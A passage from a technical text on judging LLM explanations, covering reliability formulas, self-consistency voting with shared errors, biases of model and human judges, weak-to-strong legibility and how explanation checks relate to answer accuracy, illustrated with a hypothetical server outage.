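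The ranking also depended on how Sarkar combined the data. Some prompts were tested on the same model in more than one round, and an analyst could reasonably use either the round with more computing time or the earliest one. Switching between these rules changed the results of four models and lowered the overall share of combinations with identical lists from 28% to 20%.

Nobody can repeat the full study now because the provider withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks of the measurements. Sarkar could redo the analyses only because the outputs had been stored.

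### Unreliability as a ceiling

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, explains why reproducibility matters even though it doesn't establish correctness. It treats each observed score as a true score plus a random error, like the ruler readings of a person's height. Here "true score" only means the average over endless repetitions. It doesn't mean that the score measures the right thing. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true scores:

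reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

If the true scores and the errors vary equally, the reliability is 0.5.

Random errors weaken correlations. A correlation is the covariance of two scores (how much they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Errors that are independent of everything else add nothing to the covariance on average, but they do increase the standard deviations, so the result shrinks towards zero. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives the formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced:

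observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If a model judge's marks for explanations have a reliability of 0.5, experts' marks for correctness have a reliability of 0.9, and the true correlation between them is 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.54. Even if the true correlation were 1, the observed correlation would be expected to reach only √0.45 ≈ 0.67.

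Averaging repeated marks raises the ceiling. If k marks of the same explanation have independent errors of the same size, the reliability of their average is

new reliability = k × reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability)

Averaging four marks that each have a reliability of 0.5 gives a score with a reliability of 0.8, which raises the ceiling in the example from 0.67 to 0.85.

No such formula gives a minimum, because two perfectly reliable scores have an observed correlation of 0 if their true correlation is 0. Tests of people can come close to this. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* includes two cognitive measures that are highly reliable but poorly correlated with each other.

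The formula assumes that errors are independent. If one model judge scores both clarity and correctness and gives longer explanations higher scores, the same bias affects both, and their correlation can rise above the ceiling the formula predicts.

Reliability depends on the explanations as well as the scorer. When the explanations are all about equally good, their true scores hardly vary, so even small errors make reliability low. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which a judge appears to have a reliability of 0.52, but a scorer that made no errors would get the same figure, because the set of responses largely determines it.

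Reproducibility also depends on which step is repeated. Rescoring the outage record measures only the scorer's errors. A company comparing how well two models explain outages should regenerate the explanations before scoring them, because chance variation between runs also affects the comparison. For the MARS formula, rescoring gives a perfect result, but regeneration gives a much worse one.

### When agreement does predict correctness

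The best-known argument for trusting agreement comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their method, self-consistency, has a model write several chains of thought for one question and takes the most common final answer. They reasoned that a hard problem can often be solved in many ways that all reach the one right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers.

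With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. It helped all four models that Wang and colleagues tested. The share of samples that agreed with the winning answer was also highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, so they suggest using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure.

These models are long out of date, but *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar link in five reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The method keeps the beginning of a chain of thought, has the model write the rest again, and records how often the same answer returns. Right answers returned more often than wrong ones. On four sets of mathematics and science problems, this rate was the best predictor of correctness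 in most settings. Weighting votes by it matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting, typically with a fifth to a quarter as much text.

Reproducibility can be evidence that an answer is right. It is weaker evidence that the explanation is right, because voting compares only the final answers. Ten runs could all identify the certificate as the cause and give ten different mechanisms. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the model correctly answers that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but the population figures in its reasoning are slightly wrong.

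### A vote with independent errors

Suppose there are only two suspects, release 41 and the certificate, and the model names the right one 60% of the time on every outage. With three runs, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

Five runs raise this to 68% and eleven runs to 75%, and with enough runs it approaches 100%.

With more than two possible answers, a vote can succeed even when most runs are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are diverse. If seven wrong causes each get 10% of the runs, the right one will win a large enough vote. But if a single wrong cause gets 50%, extra runs make that cause more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting made small models do worse on most of the hard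 science problems tested.

### A vote with shared errors

Runs of a model make separate random choices but share the same model, request and logs. If seeing the deployment log first leads the model to blame release 41, it may do so in every run. Suppose this makes every run wrong in 20% of outages, and each run is right 75% of the time in the other 80%. A single run is then right in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of cases overall, as before.

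| | Same chance on every outage | Shared error on 20% of outages |
|---|---|---|
| One run is right | 60% | 60% |
| Majority of 5 runs is right | 68% | 72% |
| Majority of 11 runs is right | 75% | 77% |
| Limit with more and more runs | 100% | 80% |
| Answer is wrong when all 5 runs agree | 12% | 51% |
| Answer is wrong when the 5 runs are split | 34% | 13% |

Voting still helps in the second column because the model is usually right on outages without the shared error, but accuracy can't exceed 80%. The effect on agreement is more serious. All five runs agree and are right in 0.8 × 0.75⁵ = 19% of outages. They agree and are wrong in slightly more than 20%, nearly always because of the shared error. A unanimous diagnosis is therefore wrong about half the time, and in this example the majority diagnosis is more likely to be right when the vote is split.

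### Shared errors in real models

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 265,000 sampled answers, with 50 samples per question in each run. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In every comparison, agreement among the samples was positively correlated with the majority answer being right, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

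GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on the science questions. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. A smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, was less consistent but slightly more accurate. The data came from students who wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact version of the model. Ding repeated part of the comparison with a recorded version and again found that the larger model was more consistent, but this time the two models were equally accurate.

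GPT-4.1 is an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and one might expect reasoning to break up shared errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found the opposite. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought, so Althoubi could compare each model with itself. For each problem, a collision index gives the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same:

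collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a. If five runs misdiagnose an outage, and three give release 41 as the cause while two give the database, the index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. If all five give release 41, the index is 1.

Althoubi compared two sizes of Qwen3 on five sets of problems, with eight samples per problem. Turning reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also made the models right more often, so voting didn't simply get worse. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Voting removed about a quarter of single-answer errors on that same set of mathematics problems, both with and without reasoning.

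Majority voting can correct little when a model is already very accurate. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models a law school admission test five times. GPT-5 scored 97.4% both with its first answers and with a majority vote, and the leading models repeated their few errors identically in all five samples. A unanimous answer from such a model is very likely right, but mainly because the model answers almost every question correctly.

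Changing something that shouldn't matter can sometimes reveal a shared error that further identical runs can't. Althoubi reports that when Ding shuffled the order of the answer options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. Some of the agreement had come from the position of an option rather than its content. The engineers could run a similar test by moving the deployment log to the end of the input. If the model then stopped naming release 41 as the cause, they would know that the ten matching diagnoses had depended on the order of the logs. If it still named the release, they would have ruled out only log order as a source of the agreement.

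## Ratings by model judges and by people

Rerunning a model shows whether its explanations agree with one another, but judging whether a particular explanation makes sense requires reading it. Researchers often use a model judge for this, which can grade thousands of explanations in the time an engineer needs for a few. Porbeck and colleagues used one for most of their criteria, and Zhu and colleagues used one for all 16 of their overreach questions.

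### How a rubric judge works

A rubric is a list of criteria with instructions for awarding points. The judge's prompt normally contains the question, the answer, the explanation and the rubric, and sometimes a reference answer. The judge returns a number for each criterion or a single total, often with a short justification.

*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) collects twelve criteria from earlier research. An explanation is informative if it adds relevant details, self-consistent if it doesn't contradict itself, and complete if it covers all the necessary steps and evidence. Correctness and plausibility are separate criteria, but a judge without a reference has only its own knowledge to tell them apart.

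Li and colleagues then had three models score responses from two collections in which people had picked the better of two responses. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of people's choices. People therefore seem to reward explanations for sounding right as well as for being right, so agreement with human preferences is only partly a point in a judge's favour. For some criteria, whether a higher score predicted that people would choose or reject a response depended on the judge. In one collection, people tended to reject responses that GPT-4o scored higher for conciseness, but to choose those that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher.

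### The outage under a rubric

Suppose a judge grades two explanations of the outage from 1 to 5. The first is the outage record, and the second is the short, correct explanation that scored poorly on SEF's metrics: "The certificate of the payment service had expired, and the checkout servers could not connect to it." The marks below are invented.

| Criterion | Outage record (wrong) | Certificate (right) |
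|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5 | 5 |
| Coherence | 5 | 4 |
| Informativeness | 5 | 2 |
| **Average without a reference** | **5.0** | **3.7** |
| Correctness, checked against a reference | 1 | 5 |
| **Average with a reference** | **4.0** | **4.0** |

The record scores higher when the judge has no reference because it has times, a release number and a mechanism linking cause to effect. The marks are defensible, since none of the first three criteria covers whether the account is true. Penalising unsupported information could make the scores less accurate. If the logs don't mention the certificate, the judge would mark down the true cause. It should also mark down the memory problem, but only if it detects that this claim is unsupported too.

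With a reference, the judge can detect that the record is wrong, but averaging the marks only gives the two explanations equal scores. To prevent good writing from making up for a wrong answer, the company would have to report correctness separately or require it for passing.

### How explanations change a judge's verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews known biases of model judges. A judge can rate a response higher because of its position in a pair, its length, its eloquence or an appeal to authority, or because it came from a model in the judge's own family. The judge's justification may not reveal such a bias. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that verdicts shifted with irrelevant information about who had written a response and when, while the justifications rarely mentioned it.

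An explanation can also bias the verdict on the answer it supports. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges questions about images, each with a proposed answer but no reference answer. For each one, they varied only the explanation. Of the 180 proposed answers in the main test, 96 were wrong.

| Average over 14 judges | No explanation | Plain justification | Chain of thought |
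|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

The judges became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy reflects little of this effect, falling only from 58.3% to about 56.5%, because the judges made fewer mistakes on right answers and more on wrong ones.

Cai and colleagues separate the two changes with formulas from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty:

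discrimination = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

threshold = ½ × (z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. When z is applied to the averages in the table, a plain justification raises discrimination from 0.54 to 0.61 and lowers the threshold from −0.46 to −0.84. A lower threshold means a judge accepts answers more readily. Cai and colleagues averaged over the individual judges and also found a clear shift in the threshold and no clear change in discrimination.

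The effect came from text that supported the specific answer being judged. Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. Deliberate persuasion added nothing on average. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 12.7 for a plain justification.

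Unlike the judges that became more lenient, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. GPT-5.4 mini, which had written the answers, rejected only 17.7% of the wrong ones even without an explanation, the lowest share of any judge. It probably misread many of the images in the same way when answering and when judging, which would be another case of shared errors.

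Changing the judges' instructions helped somewhat. When judges saw a persuasive explanation, telling them to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having them answer the question first raised it by 13%. But with the conservative instruction, one judge improved by 22.7 percentage points and another got worse by 1.0, so a company would have to test it on its own judge.

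### Judges that read the whole chain of thought

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) ran a similar test with text alone. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B answered factual questions and got 23.2% of them right, a figure derived from the published results. Qwen3-8B and other models then judged the answers with and without the chain of thought.

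| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The weaker judge accepted nearly everything, while the stronger one caught many more errors but rejected almost half of the correct answers. It may have penalised correct answers for the flawed reasoning behind them, a risk that Tu and colleagues point out. Both models are now dated, and whether reasoning made the judges accept more or fewer answers also depended on which model wrote it. Every judge accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1.

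One chain of thought about the girl in the music video for Green Day's "21 Guns" began by placing the song on the wrong album, then continued with a consistent story that led to the wrong person. The outage record has a similar structure, with a false claim about memory followed by steps that would make sense if the claim were true.

Tu and colleagues also added four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, to the beginning of each chain of thought. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers were the same. When the sentences came at the end instead, the rate fell only to 39.2%. GPT-4o's judgment of an answer therefore depended partly on how smoothly the reasoning read.

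A test can hide these weaknesses when most of its answers are right. On grade-school mathematics problems, where 94.0% of the answers were right, Qwen3-8B accepted 99.0% of the answers when it saw the reasoning. Its verdicts were correct 94.6% of the time, only 0.6 percentage points more than if it had accepted every answer.

### Five judges and a kappa of 0.85

Since any single judge may be biased, researchers sometimes use several and report how well they agree. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Distributional Semantics Tracing* to validate a faithfulness metric. Their method explains a model's mistakes from its internal states. It finds the words closest to the state at each layer, then replaces words in the prompt and measures how the probabilities of other words change, which gives a map of connected concepts. A short explanation in ordinary language summarises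 the map.

One example prompt describes someone seeing a trunk in a forest, then asks whether the trunk is a car part. The model answers yes. According to the explanation, the model favoured the car sense of "trunk" despite the forest setting.

The judges' rubric awards up to 4 points for identifying the relevant evidence in the prompt, up to 4 for a plausible internal mechanism, and up to 2 for being specific and free of contradictions. The forest explanation scored 9.55 out of 10. Bhatia and colleagues had five models score 100 explanations and reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, a measure of agreement among several raters:

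kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges would agree by chance a third of the time, a kappa of 0.85 means they agreed 90% of the time. Kappa is designed for categories, and the paper doesn't explain how it converted scores from 0 to 10 into categories.

High agreement shows that different model judges apply the rubric in much the same way, but it doesn't show that they are right about faithfulness. They see the prompt, the model's output and the explanation, but not the internal states that the explanation describes. According to the main text, they also see the right answer, although the printed judge prompt doesn't include it. Judges could use the right answer to tell that the model was wrong, but not why.

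Suppose the model in the forest example answers yes to every question of this kind, whatever the prompt contains. The explanation about the two senses of "trunk" would be false, but all five judges would still have the same reason to rate it highly, because the confusion is plausible and the model's answer is consistent with it.

Bhatia and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.92 between the judges' average scores and their own metric. This shows that the metric can replace the judges, but it also repeats their mistakes. A third correlation, 0.89, concerns the similarity between the method's explanations and the model's own chain of thought. But a chain of thought is itself an explanation and may not be faithful. Two texts about the forest prompt will resemble each other if both mention the forest and the trunk, regardless of what caused the model's answer. The comparison is also partly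 circular, because it uses a component of the metric that rewards similarity to the model's own reasoning.

An independent reference would need evidence from the model itself. The method collects some of this evidence when it replaces words in the prompt, but neither the kappa nor the comparison with the chain of thought tests the scores against it. In a small, informal study, people gave marks close to the judges', but they can't see the model's internal states either. On the forest-type prompts, the method averaged 0.71 for faithfulness and the next best method 0.59. The judges evidently found its explanations more convincing, which is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness. Bhatia and colleagues themselves warn that compelling maps can create an "interpretability illusion".

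### What explanations do to human readers

People who read explanations can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students worked on visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw an AI's suggested answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

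In a second study, each participant solved ten puzzles, and the AI's suggestion was wrong for four of them. Cohen and colleagues measured error recovery, the share of wrong suggestions for which a participant found the right answer anyway. Each group had 20 people, and so 80 wrong suggestions. Error recovery was 16.2% (13 of 80) for people who saw an explanation written by a language model, and 37.5% (30 of 80) for people who instead saw the probability the AI had assigned to each option.

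The first version of the paper reported significant differences in recovery (p < .001), but gave the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy. The revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gives p = .055 across the conditions with AI support and no longer claims significance. The gap could still be real, since a real difference is hard to detect with groups of 20, but the study doesn't establish that explanations prevent people from noticing errors.

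Explanations had the opposite effect on logic questions from a law school admission test. Participants who saw an explanation recovered from 47.5% of wrong suggestions and answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% and 48.5% for those who saw only the suggestion. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, but the AI models and the quality of the explanations also differed between the two tasks. Another possibility is that readers can check an argument about a logic question against the text in front of them. An engineer reading the outage record would have to look elsewhere to discover the certificate.

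Missing information seems to be especially hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people flawed chains of thought and found that omissions were the hardest errors to detect. Higher trust and agreement also went together with worse error detection. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured the result of misplaced trust directly:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

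False trust was 41.9% for participants who saw the model's reasoning and 43.6% for those who saw a summary of it. It was lowest when participants saw arguments both for and against the answer. The percentages depend partly on how many of the answers were wrong, so comparing the formats is more informative than the individual figures. In the outage, engineers might at least remember to check the memory readings if the format required a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

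### Preferred formats and false alarms

The formats people like don't necessarily help them find mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 participants GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. Some texts were correct, and others contained one inserted error. The table shows the three most popular formats. A false alarm means a participant reported an error in a correct text.

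| Format | Preferred by | False alarms | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, followed by its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A series of smaller subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats, while an ordinary chain of thought better supports checking. The evidence for the preference is weak, since 26% and 22% of 50 people are only 13 and 11 votes. The false-alarm rates also come from few cases. Each participant checked each format for errors only once, so 19.2% and 7.7% are probably 5 and 2 false alarms among 26 correct texts, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

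The difference in locating errors is harder to dismiss. The percentages are consistent with participants locating 21 of 22 errors with the ordinary chain of thought and 12 of 21 with the plan. Participants' impressions were partly right. They most often chose the subproblem format as the best for locating errors, and it came second in the test.

The study used texts from one model and participants from classes at one university. Inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, because an inserted error often contradicts the step before it, whereas the false claim about memory in the outage record fits the rest of the story.

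### Whether a weaker model can use the reasoning

Reasoning can also be tested by giving it to a weaker model. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, introduced a score called transfer utility. They cut a stronger model's chain of thought off at various points, give the first part to a weaker model, and check whether the weaker model reaches the right answer:

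transfer utility = average accuracy of the weaker model over all cut-off points

For example, suppose the weaker model solves 20%, 40%, 60% and 100% of the problems after seeing a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the reasoning. The score is 55%. If the reasoning skips the steps that the weaker model needs, so that the figures are 20%, 20%, 20% and 100%, the score is 40%. A second score measures whether the help is spread evenly, because a chain of thought could also score well on the first by stating the answer at the start.

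Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models on mathematics, graduate-level science and law school admission questions. Their summary states that the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility, but their own ranking is more mixed:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 |
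| DeepSeek R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning 32B | 58% | 2 |

The most accurate model ranked second to last in transfer utility, but two of the four most accurate models were in the top three. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. The published ranks of the 12 models alone give a correlation of only about −0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Reasoning length correlated more strongly with transfer utility (0.68), possibly because longer texts leave out fewer steps. But the ranking stayed similar after the researchers adjusted for length, so length doesn't fully explain it.

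Transfer utility measures how much a text helps a particular kind of reader. It doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct, because the scoring covers only chains of thought that end in the right answer and checks only the weaker model's final answer. For example, if release 41 had caused the outage through a wrong network address, the outage record would give the wrong mechanism but still lead a weaker model to the right cause, so it could get a high score. The score also doesn't show what drove the stronger model's answer or whether a person could follow the text.

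Transfer utility may still help to predict which reasoning a weaker model can check. Roytburg and colleagues asked small models to identify chains of thought with wrong answers, including some where a larger model had inserted an error. On mathematics problems with inserted errors, the small model Phi-3 Mini raised fewer false alarms about models with high transfer utility, and the share of its warnings that were justified correlated with transfer utility at 0.90. On the science questions, no such link remained after the researchers adjusted for length, probably because the small models didn't know enough science to recognise a false claim.

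## How explanation scores relate to accuracy

SEF's metrics, TRACE and agreement between repeated runs all correlated with accuracy to some degree, but many wrong answers also scored high on each of them. How much a high score helps to identify right answers depends on both how often right answers score high and how often wrong answers do.

### Four combinations

Suppose engineers collect a model's diagnoses of many past outages whose causes they know, and run a pass-or-fail check on each explanation. The diagnoses then fall into four groups, depending on whether the diagnosis is correct and whether its explanation passes.

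| | Explanation passes | Explanation fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The model blames the certificate, and the logs support each step | The model blames the certificate but gives a false mechanism |
| **Wrong answer** | The model blames release 41 in a complete, well-organised record | The model blames release 41 and leaves the mechanism blank |

A right answer can come with a failing explanation because the model guessed, remembered the answer, or made errors that didn't affect the result. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, mention a model that identifies a flower's species correctly but miscounts its petals. Right answers with failing explanations may be common in small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) applied an automatic score to 10,734 chains of thought from three models with 7 or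 8 billion parameters, and the reasoning behind 50 to 69% of the right answers fell below the score's threshold. The check can also wrongly reject sound reasoning that takes an unexpected form.

When an answer is wrong but its explanation passes, the explanation often starts from a false premise. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares two models' explanations of the same medical question. Both are fluent, confident and equally long, but they disagree about one anatomical fact that determines the answer. The reasoning can also be sound until the last step. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples in which a model works out the right result but then copies the wrong multiple-choice option or rounds incorrectly.

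Accuracy and the pass rate don't determine the sizes of the four groups. If 60 of 100 answers are right and 60 explanations pass, the number of right answers with passing explanations could be anything from 20 to 60.

### A hundred database questions

Dutta and Moharir (2026) published enough figures in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* to work out all four groups. They studied models that answer questions by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. In one example, the question is which region had the highest average revenue per active customer. A query that computes total revenue instead has the wrong logic, but it returns the right region if the same region leads on both measures.

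Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, answered 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a public benchmark that includes a reference query for each question. The model either wrote its query directly or first wrote a short summary of the planned operations or a "contract", a structured list of the planned tables, filters and calculations. A query counted as correct if it returned the same rows as the reference query.

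The trace is the record of the computation. It passed if:

- the query ran;
- every table and column in it existed;
- it had no critical mismatch with the reference query, such as a missing filter, a wrong link between tables, a sum instead of an average, or the wrong sorting;
- it matched the contract, if there was one.

Dutta and Moharir's full definition of trace integrity also requires that someone can inspect the trace and rerun it with the same result, but the experiment didn't score these properties separately. Their main measure is the share of right answers with failing traces:

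CAIT rate = right answers with failing traces / all right answers

CAIT stands for "correct answer / invalid trace".

| Prompt | Right answers | Passing traces | CAIT rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 20% | 39% | 55.0% |
| Summary first | 22% | 43% | 59.1% |
| Contract first | 24% | 40% | 45.8% |

With 100 questions per prompt, the percentages in the first two columns are also counts. Multiplying the right answers by the CAIT rate gives 11, 13 and 11 right answers with failing traces, which matches the counts in the paper. Subtraction gives the rest:

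| Prompt | Passes, right | Passes, wrong | Fails, right | Fails, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 9 | 30 | 11 | 50 |
| Summary first | 9 | 34 | 13 | 44 |
| Contract first | 13 | 27 | 11 | 49 |

The CAIT rate alone doesn't show whether the check helps to find right answers. It has to be compared with the share of wrong answers that have failing traces, which was only 62.5% (50 of 80) with the query-only prompt. A CAIT rate of 55% would be impressive if that share were 99%.

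### What a pass is worth

A likelihood ratio combines the two rates:

likelihood ratio of a pass = share of right answers that pass / share of wrong answers that pass

For the query-only prompt, the ratio is (9/20) / (30/80) = 1.2. Multiplying the odds that an answer is right by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, before the check and 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30 after a pass, which corresponds to a probability of 0.30 / 1.30 = 23%. A ratio of 1 would mean that a pass carries no information about whether the answer is right.

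| Prompt | Right if the trace passes | Right if the trace fails | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 9/39 (23%) | 11/61 (18%) | 1.20 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Summary first | 9/43 (21%) | 13/57 (23%) | 0.94 | 0.5 to 1.6 |
| Contract first | 13/40 (32.5%) | 11/60 (18%) | 1.52 | 0.9 to 2.5 |

A company that used the check to filter answers from the query-only prompt would discard 61 of the 100 answers, including 11 of the 20 right ones. Of the 39 answers it kept, 30 would be wrong. To raise the probability of a right answer from 20% to 80%, the company would need a check with a likelihood ratio of 16.

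The sample is small and all three intervals include 1, so the data can't establish that a pass helps at all, or which prompt makes it most informative. Dutta and Moharir give similarly wide intervals for the CAIT rates, such as 31.5 to 76.9% for the query-only prompt, and decline to rank the prompts by them.

### Errors in the checker and the reference

Dutta and Moharir also warn that their checker may reject a query that differs from the reference but is equivalent to it. Such mistakes make the check look less informative than it is, because an equivalent query returns the same rows as the reference, so each one wrongly rejected is counted as a right answer with a failing trace.

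This limits how much the mistakes can matter. If all 11 such cases for the query-only prompt were equivalent queries, all 20 right answers would pass, along with the same 30 wrong ones, and the likelihood ratio would rise from 1.2 to 1 / (30/80) = 2.7. Every answer with a failing trace would then be wrong, but so would 60% of the answers with passing traces.

It is surprising that so many passing traces gave wrong answers, since a query with the right tables, filters and calculations should usually return the right rows. The paper doesn't break these cases down, but the mismatch may have arisen because the answer check was stricter than the trace check. For instance, a query that returned an extra column might pass the trace check and still count as wrong.

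Errors in the reference queries are another likely cause of distortion. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited the same benchmark and found that 52.8% of its examples were faulty, including some with ambiguous questions. One question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query also counts kindergarten. A query that correctly left out kindergarten could fail the trace check and, if it returned a different school, the answer check too. Because the reference answer and the reference trace come from the same query, errors like this tend to make answers and traces look more closely related than they are.

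Correcting errors in a benchmark can have a large effect on accuracy alone. Jin and colleagues corrected 100 examples from the larger set that contains BIRD Mini-Dev and retested 16 systems. One system's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, and it moved from seventh place to first.

### Pooling easy and hard tasks

Task difficulty may explain much of TRACE's correlation with accuracy. Suppose a model diagnoses 100 easy outages and 100 hard ones. Its explanations of the easy outages tend to be tidy, and most pass a structural check. On the hard outages it hedges and backtracks, and most of its explanations fail.

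| Outages | Right if the explanation passes | Right if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| 100 hard | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All 200 | 78 of 100 (78%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Within each group, passing makes no difference to how often the answer is right. Across all 200 outages, though, answers are nearly twice as likely to be right when their explanations pass, and the correlation between passing and being right is 0.37. Most of SEF's correlations are no higher.

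Given the pooled figure, an engineer with a long queue of diagnoses could reasonably start with those that failed the check, because they are more likely to be wrong. But the check wouldn't help the engineer choose between two diagnoses of the same outage, and rewriting a diagnosis so that it passed wouldn't make it more likely to be right.

To remove the effect of difficulty, researchers can compare several attempts at the same question. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collected 16 chains of thought per question from ten reasoning models on mathematics and science problems. For each chain they calculated

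adjusted score = score − average score for that question

They adjusted correctness in the same way, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and then correlated the two. Questions that a model always or never got right dropped out, because its attempts at them didn't differ in correctness. In the outage example, this adjustment would reduce the correlation to zero.

Some structural features pass this stricter test. Among attempts at the same question, shorter chains were generally more often right. The most consistent predictor was the failed-step fraction:

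failed-step fraction = steps in abandoned lines of reasoning / all steps

A lower fraction was associated with higher accuracy for all ten models, in both mathematics and science. Feng and colleagues also had models attempt each problem 64 times and selected the attempt with the lowest fraction, which improved accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 10%. Deleting the abandoned lines from unsuccessful chains and letting the model continue also helped substantially.

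This is better evidence for a structural score than any correlation across benchmarks, but the score still doesn't test correctness. A step counts as failed if it is abandoned, whether or not it is false, and Feng and colleagues point out that a chain with no failed steps can end in a wrong answer. No step in the outage record is abandoned, so its failed-step fraction is zero.

### Comparing models instead of explanations

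The relationship between a score and accuracy can also look much stronger across models than across individual explanations. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues gave four models a few labelled images of each category, such as a breed of dog or cat, and asked them to classify a new image and explain the choice. A separate model rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. One was local discriminativeness, or naming features that distinguish the chosen category from the other options.

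| Model | Local discriminativeness | Accuracy when explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.18 | 96.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3.88 | 93.5% |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 3.21 | 90.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.05 | 88.6% |

The four models rank in the same order by explanation score as by accuracy, and the correlation between the two measures across models is 0.99. Across individual explanations, the correlation is only 0.21 to 0.35, depending on the explanation's format. A more capable model may write better explanations and give more correct answers, even if the quality of a particular explanation indicates little about whether its answer is correct.

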